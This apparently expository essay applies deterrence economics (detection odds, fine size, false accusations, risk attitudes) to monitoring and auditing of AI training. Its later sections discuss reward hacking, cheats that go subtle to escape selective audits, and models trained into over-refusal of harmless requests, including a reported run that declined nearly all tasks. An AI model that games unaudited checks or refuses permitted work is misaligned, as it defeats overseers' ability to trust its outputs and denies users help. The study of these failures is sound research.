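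Suppose the state adds a second test, costing $200, for every load that the first inspection flags. The test clears nine in ten innocent owners and mistakenly clears one in twenty guilty ones. The false-positive rate drops from 5% to 0.5% and the recall from 0.8 to 0.76, so d − α rises slightly, from 0.75 to 0.755, and deterrence hardly changes. If 2,500 of the 10,000 lawful loads are checked, the first inspection wrongly flags 125 of them. Retesting those 125 costs $25,000 and reduces wrongful fines from 125 to about 12.

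For the same $25,000, the state could instead watch 625 more loads at $40 each. That would increase deterrence by a quarter, or let the state cut the fine to $4,000 without weakening deterrence. But with the lower fine, innocent owners would still lose $625,000 in total, compared with $62,500 under the second test. So more checks are worth buying when the main problem is weak deterrence rather than false accusations.

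The benefit of accuracy depends on how the authority uses it. Mungan and colleagues show that when the state can adjust its standard of proof, better evidence may reduce one kind of error and increase the other. In their model, voters choose standards that lead to more convictions than is best for society, and greater accuracy can leave society worse off.

When the punishment is prison, false convictions also cost money. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) argue that society should therefore worry more about convicting the innocent than about acquitting the guilty, even if both errors weaken deterrence equally, because a wrongful acquittal at least saves the cost of a prison place.

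### Why most accusations can be false

When violations are rare, even an accurate monitor flags mostly honest tasks. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 tasks, 10 of which contain a violation. With a recall of 80%, it catches eight of the violations, and with a false-positive rate of 5%, it also flags about 50 of the 990 honest tasks. About 86% of its flags are therefore false, even though it classifies about 95% of all tasks correctly.

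Checking fewer tasks doesn't reduce the proportion of accusations that are false. If the monitor checked only 100 of them, it would on average catch 0.8 violations and make five false accusations. Successful deterrence increases the proportion. At a violation rate of 20%, a fifth of the accusations would be false, but if violations fell to one task in 1,000, about 98% would be. An authority that sets its penalties when violations are common, and keeps them after violations become rare, ends up punishing almost only the innocent. In the original example, cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% would leave about five false accusations and eight correct ones.

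### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, heavy repayment demands and unreliable suspicion ruined thousands of families. The tax authority paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and settled the amount later. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. For years the authority held that parents who could not prove they had paid their whole share were entitled to nothing and had to repay the year's full advance. A parent who had received €12,000 and could not prove payment of €500 of their share might owe the full €12,000. The authority did not have to prove fraud, because the repayment counted as recovering a benefit and not as a fine.

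The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, upheld this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could consider what parents had actually paid.

The authority's grounds for suspicion were often weak. When one anti-fraud team investigated childminding agencies, the authority stopped payments to parents because they used a suspected agency. In 2017 the National Ombudsman examined the cases of 232 such families and found that the authority's treatment of them had been disproportionately harsh. An official advisory committee, led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner, concluded in 2019 that the authority had shown institutional bias in this investigation. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that a system that automatically selected risky applications had taken into account whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. It ruled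 this unlawful and discriminatory.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). The committee concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government. The government resigned the following month. The state has since had to compensate tens of thousands of parents.

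Deterrence theory helps to explain why the policy was so destructive. Treating a missing receipt as fraud was a mistake about what a parent had done, and such mistakes reduce the reward for honesty. Suspecting parents because of the agency they used was closer to Lando's case of blaming the wrong person. Claiming honestly did not protect parents from that suspicion, so it gave them no extra reason to be honest. The all-or-nothing rule then turned each mistake into a debt that could be many times the amount in doubt. The official investigations examined whether the authority had treated parents fairly and lawfully. They did not measure how much fraud it had deterred, so they can't show whether the policy had any benefit to set against this harm.

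### Models that stop answering

A language model can avoid most penalties by declining the task, just as the honest factory owner can by closing down. Whether declining earns a better score than attempting the task depends on how the developer scores right answers, wrong answers and refusals.

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores best by always guessing when it is unsure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring encourages models to state falsehoods with confidence. The paper proposes telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The deduction is three points at a threshold of 75% and nine at 90%. Answering then raises the model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above the threshold.

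This scheme assumes that the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that every answer earns 1, that a grader deducts F from each answer it flags, and that declining earns 0. If the grader checks every answer, a model that is right with probability c gains from answering only when

c > (d − 1/F)/(d − α).

With a recall of 0.8 and a penalty of 5, a model gains by answering only when it is more than 75% confident, provided the grader never flags a correct answer. A false-positive rate of 5% raises this threshold to 80%, and a rate of 15% raises it to 92%. At 20%, even a model that is certain to be right gains nothing by answering.

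The same arithmetic can lead to over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests. Suppose a safety monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers about cooking and 30% of harmless answers about chemistry. With a reward of 1 for answering and a penalty of 5 for being flagged, the average reward is 0.95 for the cooking answers and −0.5 for the chemistry answers. Training then teaches the model to refuse harmless chemistry questions. A bonus of 0.6 for answering, like the subsidy for factory owners, would give those answers a positive average reward. If the monitor catches 80% of harmful answers, they would still average −2.4 with the bonus, so it would not encourage them.

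Random false positives mostly add noise to training, because they reduce the reward for all honest work. Systematic ones, like those on chemistry, train the model to avoid whatever the monitor tends to flag wrongly. The monitor's overall error rate can therefore look low even when its errors on one subject cause most of the harm to training.

Agarwal and colleagues saw an extreme case of abstention when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code. The model received a reward of 1 for a program that passed the tests, 0 for one that failed and 0.1 for declining to answer. By the end of training it rarely gave a wrong answer, but only because it declined 97.5% of the validation tasks. It solved just 1.5% of them. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, it declined all 400 tasks.

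Here the cause was a small reward for declining, not a heavy penalty for failing. But rewarding declining is equivalent to penalizing failure in this kind of training, which compares rewards within a group. Subtracting 0.1 from every score gives 0 for declining, 0.9 for success and −0.1 for failure, and leaves all the advantages unchanged. With these scores, declining is better only when the chance of success is below 10%.

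GRPO, the algorithm they used, may explain why the model declined so much more than that. In standard GRPO, if seven of eight attempts fail and the eighth declines, the declining attempt receives an advantage of +2.65, however small its reward. If two attempts succeed, five fail and one declines, its advantage is only −0.38. Training on many tasks that the model never solves could therefore push it strongly towards declining, and this could spread to tasks it can solve. This was a single training run, but Agarwal and colleagues note that several other groups have also seen fixed rewards for abstention lead to near-universal refusal.

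Their main method did better by changing the rewards during training, as part of a game between the model and an auditor. On the validation tasks, wrong answers fell from 62% to 29% of all responses, including those in which the model declined to answer. Under fixed rewards, they stayed near 60%. On LiveCodeBench, the model answered 57% of the tasks wrongly, compared with 84% for a model trained with a simple right-or-wrong reward. But it declined so often that it solved fewer problems than that model, and it scored below even the original, untrained model on the researchers' own measure of overall value. They attribute this to a balance between answering and declining that suited the training tasks but not the new ones.

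## Attitudes to risk and misjudged chances of being caught

In Becker's argument, a 20% chance of a $5,000 fine and a 2% chance of a $50,000 fine are equal threats. They are equal only to people who are risk neutral and know both numbers. Many people dislike large risks, some enjoy them, and few know how likely they are to be caught. Raising the fine and lowering the chance of being caught, while keeping the expected penalty the same, can therefore strengthen or weaken deterrence.

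### Risk-averse and risk-seeking owners

Economists describe a person's attitude to risk with a utility function U(w), the value the person places on having wealth w. The person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, the probability-weighted average of U over the possible outcomes. If U is concave, meaning it flattens as wealth grows, each further dollar lost hurts more than the one before, and the person is risk averse. A person with a convex U is risk-seeking, because each further dollar lost hurts less.

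Suppose two factory owners each have $50,000 and can pay $900 to truck a load of waste to a licensed site. An owner who dumps the load instead saves the $900 but pays a fine if an inspector notices. The first owner is risk-averse, with concave utility √w, where w is wealth, and the second is risk-seeking, with convex utility w². The table shows the certain loss that each would find as bad as the risk of the fine.

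| p | F | Risk-neutral owner | Risk-averse owner (√w) | Risk-seeking owner (w²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $5,000 | $1,000 | $1,021 | $959 |
| 0.05 | $20,000 | $1,000 | $1,121 | $807 |
| 0.02 | $50,000 | $1,000 | $1,980 | $503 |

In the last row, for example, the risk-averse owner has an expected utility of 0.98 × √50, or 6.93, with wealth in thousands of dollars. A guaranteed $48,020 gives the same utility, so the risk is as bad for the owner as losing $1,980 for certain.

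Each owner pays for the truck if the figure is above $900, so the risk-averse owner complies in every row and the risk-seeking owner only in the first.

The same difference appears when the state starts from the middle row and doubles either p or the fine. Doubling p raises the risk-averse owner's figure from $1,121 to $2,229, and doubling the fine raises it to $2,726. For the risk-seeker, doubling p raises the figure from $807 to $1,626, but doubling the fine raises it only to $1,215.

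Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, derives the general condition from Becker's model. A small percentage rise in p reduces expected utility in proportion to the whole drop that the fine causes, U(y) − U(y − F), where y is the person's wealth. The same percentage rise in F reduces it in proportion to F × U′(y − F), where U′ is the slope of the utility curve. The probability therefore matters more when

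[U(y) − U(y − F)] / F > U′(y − F),

which means that the average slope over the loss is greater than the slope at its lower end. This holds for a convex curve. A concave curve is steepest at the lower end, so the fine matters more.

GRPO compresses large penalties, so their frequency matters more than their size. The same is true for the risk-seeking owner, although a training algorithm has no attitude to risk.

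### Why offenders might respond more to certainty

When Becker was writing, people with experience of the courts said that the chance of conviction deters crime more than the length of the sentence. Becker noted that none of the prominent theories of crime explained this, but that his own model did if offenders sought risk, "at least in the relevant region of punishments". Oddly, this would mean that the marginal offender earns less from crime than from a safer legal job, because people who enjoy risk accept lower average pay for risky work. Whether crime pays better than legal work would then depend on offenders' attitudes to risk, not on how efficient the police are.

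The inference is weaker when the penalty is prison, because a sentence twice as long may not be twice as bad. Suppose someone gives each year in prison 80% of the weight of the year before. If the first year counts as 1, five years count as 3.4, ten as 4.5 and twenty as 4.9. Doubling a ten-year sentence and halving p leaves the expected number of years unchanged but reduces the deterrent by about 45%. In their survey *law, public enforcement of* (2008), Polinsky and Shavell add that the first years may also be the worst because of brutal treatment and the stigma of having been in prison. Someone who dislikes gambles with money can therefore still act like a risk-seeker about prison terms.

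Offenders may also discount the future monetary benefits of crime. Mungan and Klick show in *Discounting and Criminals' Implied Risk Preferences* that such offenders can respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity without being risk-seekers.

An offender who is caught may also lose more than the official penalty. Suppose the state takes back the $900 that an owner saved by tipping and adds a $1,000 fine. Doubling p doubles the expected loss of both sums, while doubling the fine doesn't change the expected loss of the $900. Even someone who mildly dislikes risk would then respond more to p than to the fine.

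Stigma works in the same way, since people can lose their jobs and friends over a conviction, however short the sentence. *The certainty versus the severity of punishment, repeat offenders, and stigmatization* (Mungan, 2017) uses stigma and repeat offending to reconcile experimental results with the common belief among criminologists. People who already have a conviction have less reputation to lose (Mapping Ignorance, *Crime deterrence*, 2017).

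*Some Experimental Evidence on Differences between Student and Prisoner Reactions* (Block and Gerety, 1995) reports a price-fixing experiment in which students responded more to larger fines and prisoners responded more to a higher probability of detection. The prisoners' behaviour appears to support Becker. However, Jing and Riyanto (2022), in *Certainty and Severity of Punishment in Crime and Corruption Deterrence*, note that roughly 65–70% of both groups gave risk-averse answers to Block and Gerety's hypothetical questions about risk. The prisoners looked like risk-seekers only in decisions with real money. This is a reason to trust the behaviour over the questionnaire, but it comes from a single experiment.

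### The burden of risk

In *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (1979), Polinsky and Shavell showed that people's dislike of risk can make the maximum fine a mistake, even though it also makes a rare large fine a stronger deterrent. Some people offend whatever the policy, and the risk they bear is a loss to society. The fine itself is a transfer of money, but nobody gains from the worry about a ruinous one.

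Suppose again that owners tip 100 of the 10,000 loads a year whatever the policy, and that checks cost the same as before. Each owner has $50,000 and the utility function √w. In each row of the table, p is just high enough to deter as strongly as a 20% chance of a $5,000 fine.

| Fine | p needed | Average fine per tipped load | Burden of risk per tipped load | Yearly cost of checks | Checks plus burden of risk |
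|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.2 | $1,000 | $21 | $100,000 | $102,100 |
| $20,000 | 0.0455 | $911 | $110 | $22,800 | $33,800 |
| $50,000 | 0.0103 | $513 | $508 | $5,100 | $55,900 |

Under each of the three fines, the risk of being fined is as bad for an owner who tips as losing $1,021 for certain. With the smallest fine, the state collects nearly all of that amount as revenue. With the largest, it collects only half, and the other half is a burden on owners that benefits no one. Polinsky and Shavell attribute their result to this fall in revenue, which can outweigh the savings on enforcement. Here the best of the three fines is $20,000, although every owner could pay $50,000. If owners tipped only ten loads, the burden of risk would be a tenth as large and the maximum fine would be best.

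The 1979 argument concerned acts that some people ought to commit because their gain exceeds the harm they cause. Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, extended it to acts that nobody should commit, such as tax evasion. It still applies there because deterring everyone may be too expensive, and the people who are not deterred bear the risk of a fine.

In one of Kaplow's examples, everyone starts with wealth of 12 and the act does harm of 1. Nine people in ten would gain 0.1 from it and the rest would gain 1. The best policy deters only the larger group, with a fine of 9.84 and a 0.006 probability of being caught. The expected fine is about 0.06, less than the gain of 0.1, but the larger group complies because its members dislike risk. The fine of 9.84 is lower than the roughly 11.9 the state could have set.

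When enforcement is cheaper, Kaplow finds that the best policy is instead to deter everyone with the maximum fine, including people whose gain equals the harm they do. Stopping those people has no direct benefit, but once everyone complies, nobody bears the risk of being fined.

In Kaplow's first example, the best fine is 83% of the maximum, so this argument need not lead to moderate fines. Kaplow also notes that most real fines are tiny compared with offenders' wealth, and that the burden of risk can't justify fines so low that raising them slightly would add almost no risk. The argument doesn't apply if people can avoid all penalties by meeting a clear standard and the authority makes no mistakes.

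Risk aversion has the opposite effect for prison. If each further year in prison is worse than the last, longer sentences allow the state to cut p more than proportionally. Prisoners then serve less time in total, which reduces both spending and suffering. Polinsky and Shavell therefore find a stronger case for the maximum sentence when people are risk averse about prison than when they are risk neutral. For the reasons given above, they think risk seeking, where each further year is less bad than the last, is particularly important in practice. The best sentence may then be below the maximum.

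### Random mistakes about p

Even risk-neutral people can respond differently to two equal expected penalties if they don't know the chance of being caught. In *Optimal Sanctions When Individuals Are Imperfectly Informed About the Probability of Apprehension*, Bebchuk and Kaplow (1992) ask whether most people would know that the chance of a ticket is 2.74% for double-parking and 0.89% for speeding. They assume that people's estimates are right on average, with some too high and some too low.

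In their example, an act causes harm of 10. The state can use a sanction of 500 with a probability of 2%, or a sanction of 100 with a probability of 10%. Half the population overestimates the probability by one percentage point and half underestimates it by the same amount. Under the first policy, people expect to lose either 15 or 5. Under the second, they expect to lose either 11 or 9. The heavier sanction magnifies the same error, so it deters some people too much and others too little.

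More generally, if some people estimate p as p + e and others as p − e, the expected penalties they perceive differ by 2eF. Raising p and lowering F in proportion narrows this gap if e becomes a smaller fraction of p. In the example, the second policy would still narrow the gap if the error at 10% were four percentage points. If it were five points, the error would be half of p under both policies, and checking more often would not narrow the gap.

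An authority that wants to prevent every offence has to deter the people who underestimate p. If factory owners misjudge p by one percentage point and face a 20% chance of a $5,000 fine, even those who underestimate p expect to lose $950 by tipping, so they all pay $900 for the truck. If the fine is $50,000 and p is 2%, the half who underestimate p expect to lose $500, so they tip. Deterring them would take a fine of more than $90,000, which the owners in the earlier example couldn't pay.

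Bebchuk and Kaplow think it plausible that people's errors in estimating their chance of being caught are relatively larger when that chance is very low, but they had no measurements and called for research. Estimates can also lag behind policy. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of an authority that raises the chance of being caught from 10% to 15% when people take a year or more to notice the change. The extra checks would cost money from the start but deter few additional people before they noticed. People may also have only a vague idea of how severe penalties are. If sentences for robbery range from one month to ten years and people know only the range, raising the average may have little effect.

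### What prospect theory predicts

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, describes a more regular departure from expected utility. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they respond to a probability p as if it were a decision weight π(p). In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula

π(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

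to people's choices between gambles, and found a γ of about 0.69 for losses. They also estimated that the pain of losing x grows in proportion to x^0.88, so that doubling a loss makes it about 1.84 times as bad.

With these figures, probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.02 receive weights of about 0.26, 0.11 and 0.06, so a 2% chance gets about three times its proper weight. For an owner who also sees the cost of the truck as a loss, the three standard pairs of p and F are as bad as certain losses of $1,068, $1,652 and $2,136. The rare, heavy fine deters this owner most, even though the curve for losses alone would make the owner risk-seeking.

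According to Mapping Ignorance, Durlauf and Nagin argued in 2011 that when people overestimate rare events, a small change in a very low probability can have a large effect. In the formula above, raising p from 2% to 3% adds nearly two percentage points of weight. But doubling p from 2% to 4% raises the weight by only 55%, while doubling the fine raises the pain by 84%. Overweighting can therefore explain strong reactions to a few extra patrols, but with these figures, a rise in severity should deter more than the same proportional rise in p.

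These predictions apply to rare events that people take seriously. Kahneman and Tversky warned that people either give very unlikely events too much weight or ignore them. If half the owners treat a 2% chance of being caught as zero, no fine will deter that half.

Experience can make this more likely. At a detection probability of 0.02, an owner who tips twenty loads has a 67% chance of never paying a fine, compared with about 1% at a probability of 0.2. People who learn odds from their own experience often give rare events too little weight, so Becker's policy may deter newcomers more than habitual offenders.

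### Laboratory tests

In the field, p and F usually change along with much else, so experimenters have tested them separately with small sums of money. Friesen ran the most direct test with 139 students at the University of Queensland in 2009. In each of 30 periods, students chose either to pay a known cost to comply with a regulation or to risk an inspection and a fine. Friesen varied the inspection probability and the fine while holding their product constant. A separate set of lottery choices showed that 83% of the students were risk averse, 13% were risk neutral and 4% were risk seeking.

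Large, rare fines deterred more than small, frequent ones, as the theory predicts for such a group. When complying cost $11 and the expected fine was $10, 72% of students complied under the largest fine, compared with 30% under the smallest. Across all periods in which complying cost more than the expected fine, raising the inspection probability by one percentage point and cutting the fine to keep the expected fine the same lowered the chance of compliance by slightly less than one percentage point.

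The effect was not uniform. When complying cost $5 and the expected fine was $4, compliance was 33% with a fine of $20 and a probability of 0.2. It rose to 49% with a fine of $10 and a probability of 0.4, then fell to 17% with still smaller fines. When complying cost less than the expected fine, most comparisons showed no significant difference. This case matters more for an authority that wants full compliance, since it would set the expected fine above the gain from not complying. Friesen's uncertain inspections had probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, so the experiment didn't test checks as rare as one in fifty.

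In *Theft and Deterrence*, Harbaugh, Mocan and Visser (2011) let 116 high school and college students in Oregon steal up to $8 from an anonymous classmate. The students chose among thefts with different rewards, fines and chances of being caught, and 47% of them stole at every opportunity. A 10% rise in the probability of being caught reduced theft by about 4%, and a 10% rise in the fine reduced it by about 3%. The researchers say students responded more strongly to the fine, but these figures show a slightly stronger response to the probability. Caught thieves also had to return the money, which gives a higher probability an advantage over a higher fine as a deterrent, even among people who dislike risk.

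In the same experiment, raising either the fine or the chance of being caught reduced theft more when the other was high. This follows because the expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught, p. An extra $1 of fine adds 50 cents to the expected penalty when p is 0.5 but only 2 cents when p is 0.02.

Jing and Riyanto's experiment suggests that severe penalties may deter only if detection is likely enough. One player decides whether to commit a crime and can bribe a monitor to report that nothing happened. The monitor loses a wage if a false report is discovered, so the wage acts as the penalty. The researchers compared a high probability of discovery and a low wage with a low probability and a high wage, keeping the expected penalty the same. They then raised either the probability or the wage from each starting point.

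When the probability started high, raising it reduced both corruption and crime. Raising the wage reduced only corruption, and by a smaller amount. When the probability started low, neither change had a significant effect, though corruption appeared to rise with the wage. Players reacted immediately to a higher probability but gradually to a higher wage.

In a 2018 bribery experiment, Banerjee and Mitra found nearly the opposite. High fines with a low probability of detection reduced officials' demands for bribes, whereas low fines with a high probability had no significant effect. Jing and Riyanto object that the control group faced no chance of punishment, but this doesn't explain why rare, heavy fines did better than frequent, light ones. The bribes also differed, since Banerjee and Mitra studied officials who demand money for a service people are already entitled to.

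Some experiments contradict the rule that stronger penalties reduce offending. In *An experimental test of the deterrence hypothesis*, Hörisch and Strassmair (2008) found that people stole more from another player as the deterrent grew stronger, except when it was very strong. Only the selfish players behaved as the theory predicts. A mild penalty could therefore lead to more offending than no penalty if it weakens people's sense of fairness without deterring anyone.

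Field evidence does not clearly show whether the size of a fine or the chance of being caught deters people more. In *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote report that drivers in the United States and Israel ran far fewer red lights after either one increased. In *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, Friesen and Earnhart (2012) found that regulated facilities responded equally to the size and the likelihood of fines.

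### Police and prison

Research on crime favours certainty more strongly. In an influential 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the chance of being caught deters people far more than the punishment does. The National Institute of Justice, the US justice department's research agency, summarised the review in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016). According to the agency, even draconian punishment does little to deter offenders who think they are unlikely to be caught. This directly contradicts the policy of rare checks and extreme penalties.

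Nagin later made the claim more precise in *Deterrence*, arguing that the certainty of being caught deters crime, rather than the severity of the punishment. In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) found considerable evidence that crime responds to police, and far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sentences.

The effect of police on crime is hard to measure because cities hire more officers when crime rises, which can make police appear to cause crime. So researchers have looked for changes in policing unrelated to the local crime rate. After a terrorist attack on a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in 1994, the government posted guards outside Jewish institutions across the city. Di Tella and Schargrodsky found that car thefts fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks, with little change a block or two away.

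In a separate study of 242 American cities between 1960 and 2010, Chalfin and McCrary corrected for errors in police counts. They estimated that 10% more police reduced murder by about 6.7%, all violent crime by 3.4% and property crime by 1.7%.

These figures don't measure the response to p itself. A 10% increase in officers may raise the chance of arrest by more or less than 10%. A guard outside a building can also physically prevent a theft, and arresting active offenders prevents further crimes by holding them in custody. The results support spending on police, but they are weaker evidence that people weigh a high p more heavily than a high F.

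Longer sentences do deter some people. In 2006 the Italian parliament passed a pardon that released more than 20,000 prisoners who had up to three years left to serve. Any of them who committed another serious crime within five years would have to serve their remaining time on top of the new sentence. Two people with the same original sentence could therefore face different penalties for a new crime only because one had entered prison earlier.

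In a 2009 study by Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, each extra month of expected sentence lowered the chance of returning to prison within seven months by 0.16 percentage points, or about 1.3%. This is good evidence that severity matters, because the extra months depended largely on the date of imprisonment.

In a 2007 study of California's three-strikes law, Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with people who had stood trial for two qualifying offences but been convicted of only one. The threat of at least 25 years in prison reduced felony arrests in the first group by 17–20%, less than the 28% that Iyengar estimated. Helland and Tabarrok estimated that the law cost about $148,000 per crime prevented, several times the average cost of a crime to society, and argued that the same money would prevent far more crime if spent on police.

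The Italian and Californian results are consistent if people discount later years in prison. If someone gives each year 80% of the weight of the year before, adding a second year to a one-year sentence raises the deterrent by 80%, while adding ten years to a ten-year sentence raises it by only 11%. Studies that find little response to severity often examine changes to sentences that were already long.

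A 2003 review by Doob and Webster, cited by Jing and Riyanto, concluded that sentence severity has no effect on crime and criticised the methods of studies that had found an effect. The Italian study appeared later and avoids many of those problems. Durlauf and Nagin (2009) tentatively concluded that studies of particular policy changes consistently find that higher penalties prevent some crime, though part of the effect comes from keeping offenders locked up.

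Laboratory and crime research may disagree largely because they study different kinds of penalty. Friesen's students were told their chance of being caught and faced fines that grew in exact proportion. Offenders have to guess their chance of being caught, and they may give little weight to the last years of a long sentence. The crime evidence is therefore a strong objection to replacing police with very long sentences, but a weaker objection to replacing inspections with large fines that offenders know about and can pay.

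### Swift and certain probation

In a review of research on compliance, Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE) followed the same order of priorities. Under ordinary probation, officers often overlooked several failed drug tests or missed appointments before asking a judge to impose a long prison term. HOPE tested people frequently and at random, and jailed them for a few days after each violation.

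Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman evaluated HOPE in a randomised trial with 493 probationers. Short, predictable penalties appeared to work far better than long, unlikely ones. After a year, 21% of the HOPE group had been arrested for a new crime, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. The HOPE group also failed fewer of their drug tests (13% compared with 46%) and spent about half as many days in prison.

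Later trials did not reproduce this success. The federal government funded a test of the same model with about 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Lattimore and colleagues reported in 2016 that 40% of the HOPE group and 44% of those on ordinary probation were arrested again, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A similar programme in Delaware also failed to reduce drug use or new arrests.

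The four sites generally followed the model closely, so poor delivery does not easily explain the results. Ordinary probation may have been better there than in Hawaii, or the first trial's success may have depended on the judge who created the programme. The trials also changed testing and the speed and severity of punishment together, so even consistent success would not have shown which of them mattered.

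## Learning from rare checks by weighting them more heavily

Survey statisticians often check a small sample to estimate something about a whole population. Their standard method gives each check more weight when checks are rarer. In AI training, this method produces the same rare, heavy penalties that Becker argued for, and it lets us easily calculate how much those penalties hinder the model's learning.

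### Weights that make up for missing checks

In 1952 the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published a way to estimate a total from a sample in which some units are more likely to appear than others. Their method, called *inverse-probability weighting*, weights each sampled unit by one divided by its probability of being in the sample.

Suppose a region has 100 large factories that each dump 40 loads of waste a year and 900 small ones that each dump two. Inspectors visit a random half of the large factories and a random tenth of the small ones. They find 2,000 loads at the large factories and 180 at the small ones. Each visited large factory represents two large factories, and each visited small one represents ten small ones, so the estimate is 2,000 × 2 + 180 × 10, or 5,800 loads, which is the true total. Scaling up the sample without these weights would give more than 15,000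 loads.

In training, the unknown quantity is the gold reward of each rollout. The developer knows every proxy reward and checks a random share a of the rollouts. Let C be 1 if someone checks a rollout and 0 if nobody does. The corrected reward is

proxy + (C/a) × (gold − proxy).

Its average is the gold reward:

1. With probability 1 − a, nobody checks the rollout and it keeps its proxy reward.
2. With probability a, someone checks it and it receives proxy + (gold − proxy)/a.
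3. The average is (1 − a) × proxy + a × proxy + (gold − proxy), which equals gold.

An estimate like this is *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average even if single values are far off. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that the average gradient is then the same as if everything were checked, provided the algorithm doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a cheat has a proxy reward of 1 and a gold reward of 0. It keeps the 1 if nobody checks it and loses 1/a if someone does. The deduction is therefore 5 at a checking rate of 0.2, 20 at 0.05 and 50 at 0.02. If checks never miss a violation, p equals a, and these are the three standard points on the equal-expected-penalty line. The deduction is then Bentham's fine, h/p, with the amount by which the proxy overrates the output in place of the harm. Unlike a fine, the correction can also be a bonus.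 At a checking rate of 0.02, a good answer that the proxy underrates by 0.1 gains 5 when someone checks it.

### The price in variance

If pF = 1, a violation loses 1/p with probability p and nothing otherwise. The average loss is 1 and the average squared loss is p × 1/p², or 1/p. The variance is therefore

1/p − 1 = (1 − p)/p.

Because the average is 1, the square root of this variance equals the ratio Becker used to measure the inequality of punishment. The table shows how this ratio affects a training program's estimate of the average penalty from a batch of violations.

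| p | F | Variance | Chance that 64 violations all escape | Violations needed for a standard error of 0.25 | Expected number caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 4 | almost 0 | 64 | 13 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 19 | 4% | 304 | 15 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 49 | 27% | 784 | 16 |

At the lowest checking rate, the program needs about twelve times as many violations to estimate the penalty equally well, but the number it has to catch rises only slightly. This undermines Becker's saving, because training changes a model only through the penalties it receives. Checking less often reduces the cost per rollout, but the developer then has to generate more rollouts to catch about as many violations as before.

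Noise in the reward makes the gradient noisier. Suppose one rollout in twenty cheats and the gold reward is either 0 or 1, so its variance is at most 0.25. Averaged over all rollouts, the weighted penalty adds 0.2 to the variance at p = 0.2 and 2.45 at p = 0.02. If the gold reward's variance is at its maximum, the total rises from 0.45 to 2.7, and the developer needs roughly six times as many rollouts in each update to keep the noise the same.

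Rare, heavy penalties also discourage behavior unrelated to the cheat. A penalty of 50 applies to everything in the caught rollout, including any sound code. Over thousands of steps these effects would average out, but a model may change a great deal before then. Wang and colleagues recorded advantages as low as −28.7 at p = 0.02, compared with −7.5 at p = 0.2, and found that a few penalized samples dominated each update.

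### Where the weighting goes wrong

The proof assumes that the developer knows each rollout's chance of being checked. A developer who wants to catch more violations per check will look at suspicious outputs first. Suppose a fifth of all cheats are blatant and have a 50% chance of being checked, while the rest are subtle and have a 2% chance. The overall checking rate for cheats is 11.6%. If the developer divides every correction by 0.116, the corrections subtract an average of 4.3 from a blatant cheat with a gain of 1, but only 0.17 from a subtle cheat with the same gain. Training would then replace blatant cheating with subtle cheating.

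Dividing each correction by the probability that its output was checked, 0.5 or 0.02, brings both averages back to 1. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) recommends this for audits of noisy measurements, but warns that small probabilities produce large weights, which make the corrections unstable. The developer must also record the probabilities, as *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) points out for a similar estimate that combines cheap scores with selective audits.

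Weighting cannot help with behaviour that nobody ever checks, because there are no results to weight. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) consider an automatic test that accepts two kinds of answer, only one of which is correct. If the other kind were correct instead, the model would still produce the same answers and receive the same rewards. The training record would be identical, so no monitor with access only to this record can tell the two cases apart. Moya, Thornley and Lin also prove that no adjustment to training based on the record alone can guarantee less cheating without risking correct answers.

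Their proof concerns training with no audits at all, but the reasoning also applies to any behaviour that is never audited. A model might still stop cheating in unaudited cases because it generalises from audited ones, but the weighting doesn't guarantee this. Auditing such behaviour one time in a thousand would make the correction unbiased again, with a variance of 999.

Checkers also miss some cheating. If their recall is d and they accept the proxy reward for anything they miss, the average corrected reward is proxy + d(gold − proxy). With a recall of 0.8, a cheat that inflates the proxy reward by 1 still gains 0.2 on average. Dividing the correction by p instead of a fixes this if the misses are random. But a recall of 0.8 can also mean that checkers always find four common kinds of cheating and never find a fifth. The average penalty for the fifth kind is then zero, and the extra division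 by 0.8 only increases the penalty for the other four.

Finally, the training algorithm can undo the weights. Li and colleagues calculate an example with GRPO in which four of eight rollouts cheat. The sum of the cheats' advantages, divided by eight, is +0.47 without checks and −0.47 if the developer checks every rollout that passes the cheap test. With weighted random checks on 28% of the passing rollouts, it is +0.02. Nearly all of the push against cheating disappears because standardisation caps the large penalty on each caught cheat.

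The fix is to standardise first and weight afterwards, a method Li and colleagues take from a 2026 article by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman. The program audits a whole group with probability q, calculates how much the audit changes each advantage, and divides that change by q. The average is then the same as under a full audit, even with GRPO's division. The variance is (1 − q)/q times the squared change, so rare checks still make it large.

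### Predictions that reduce the noise

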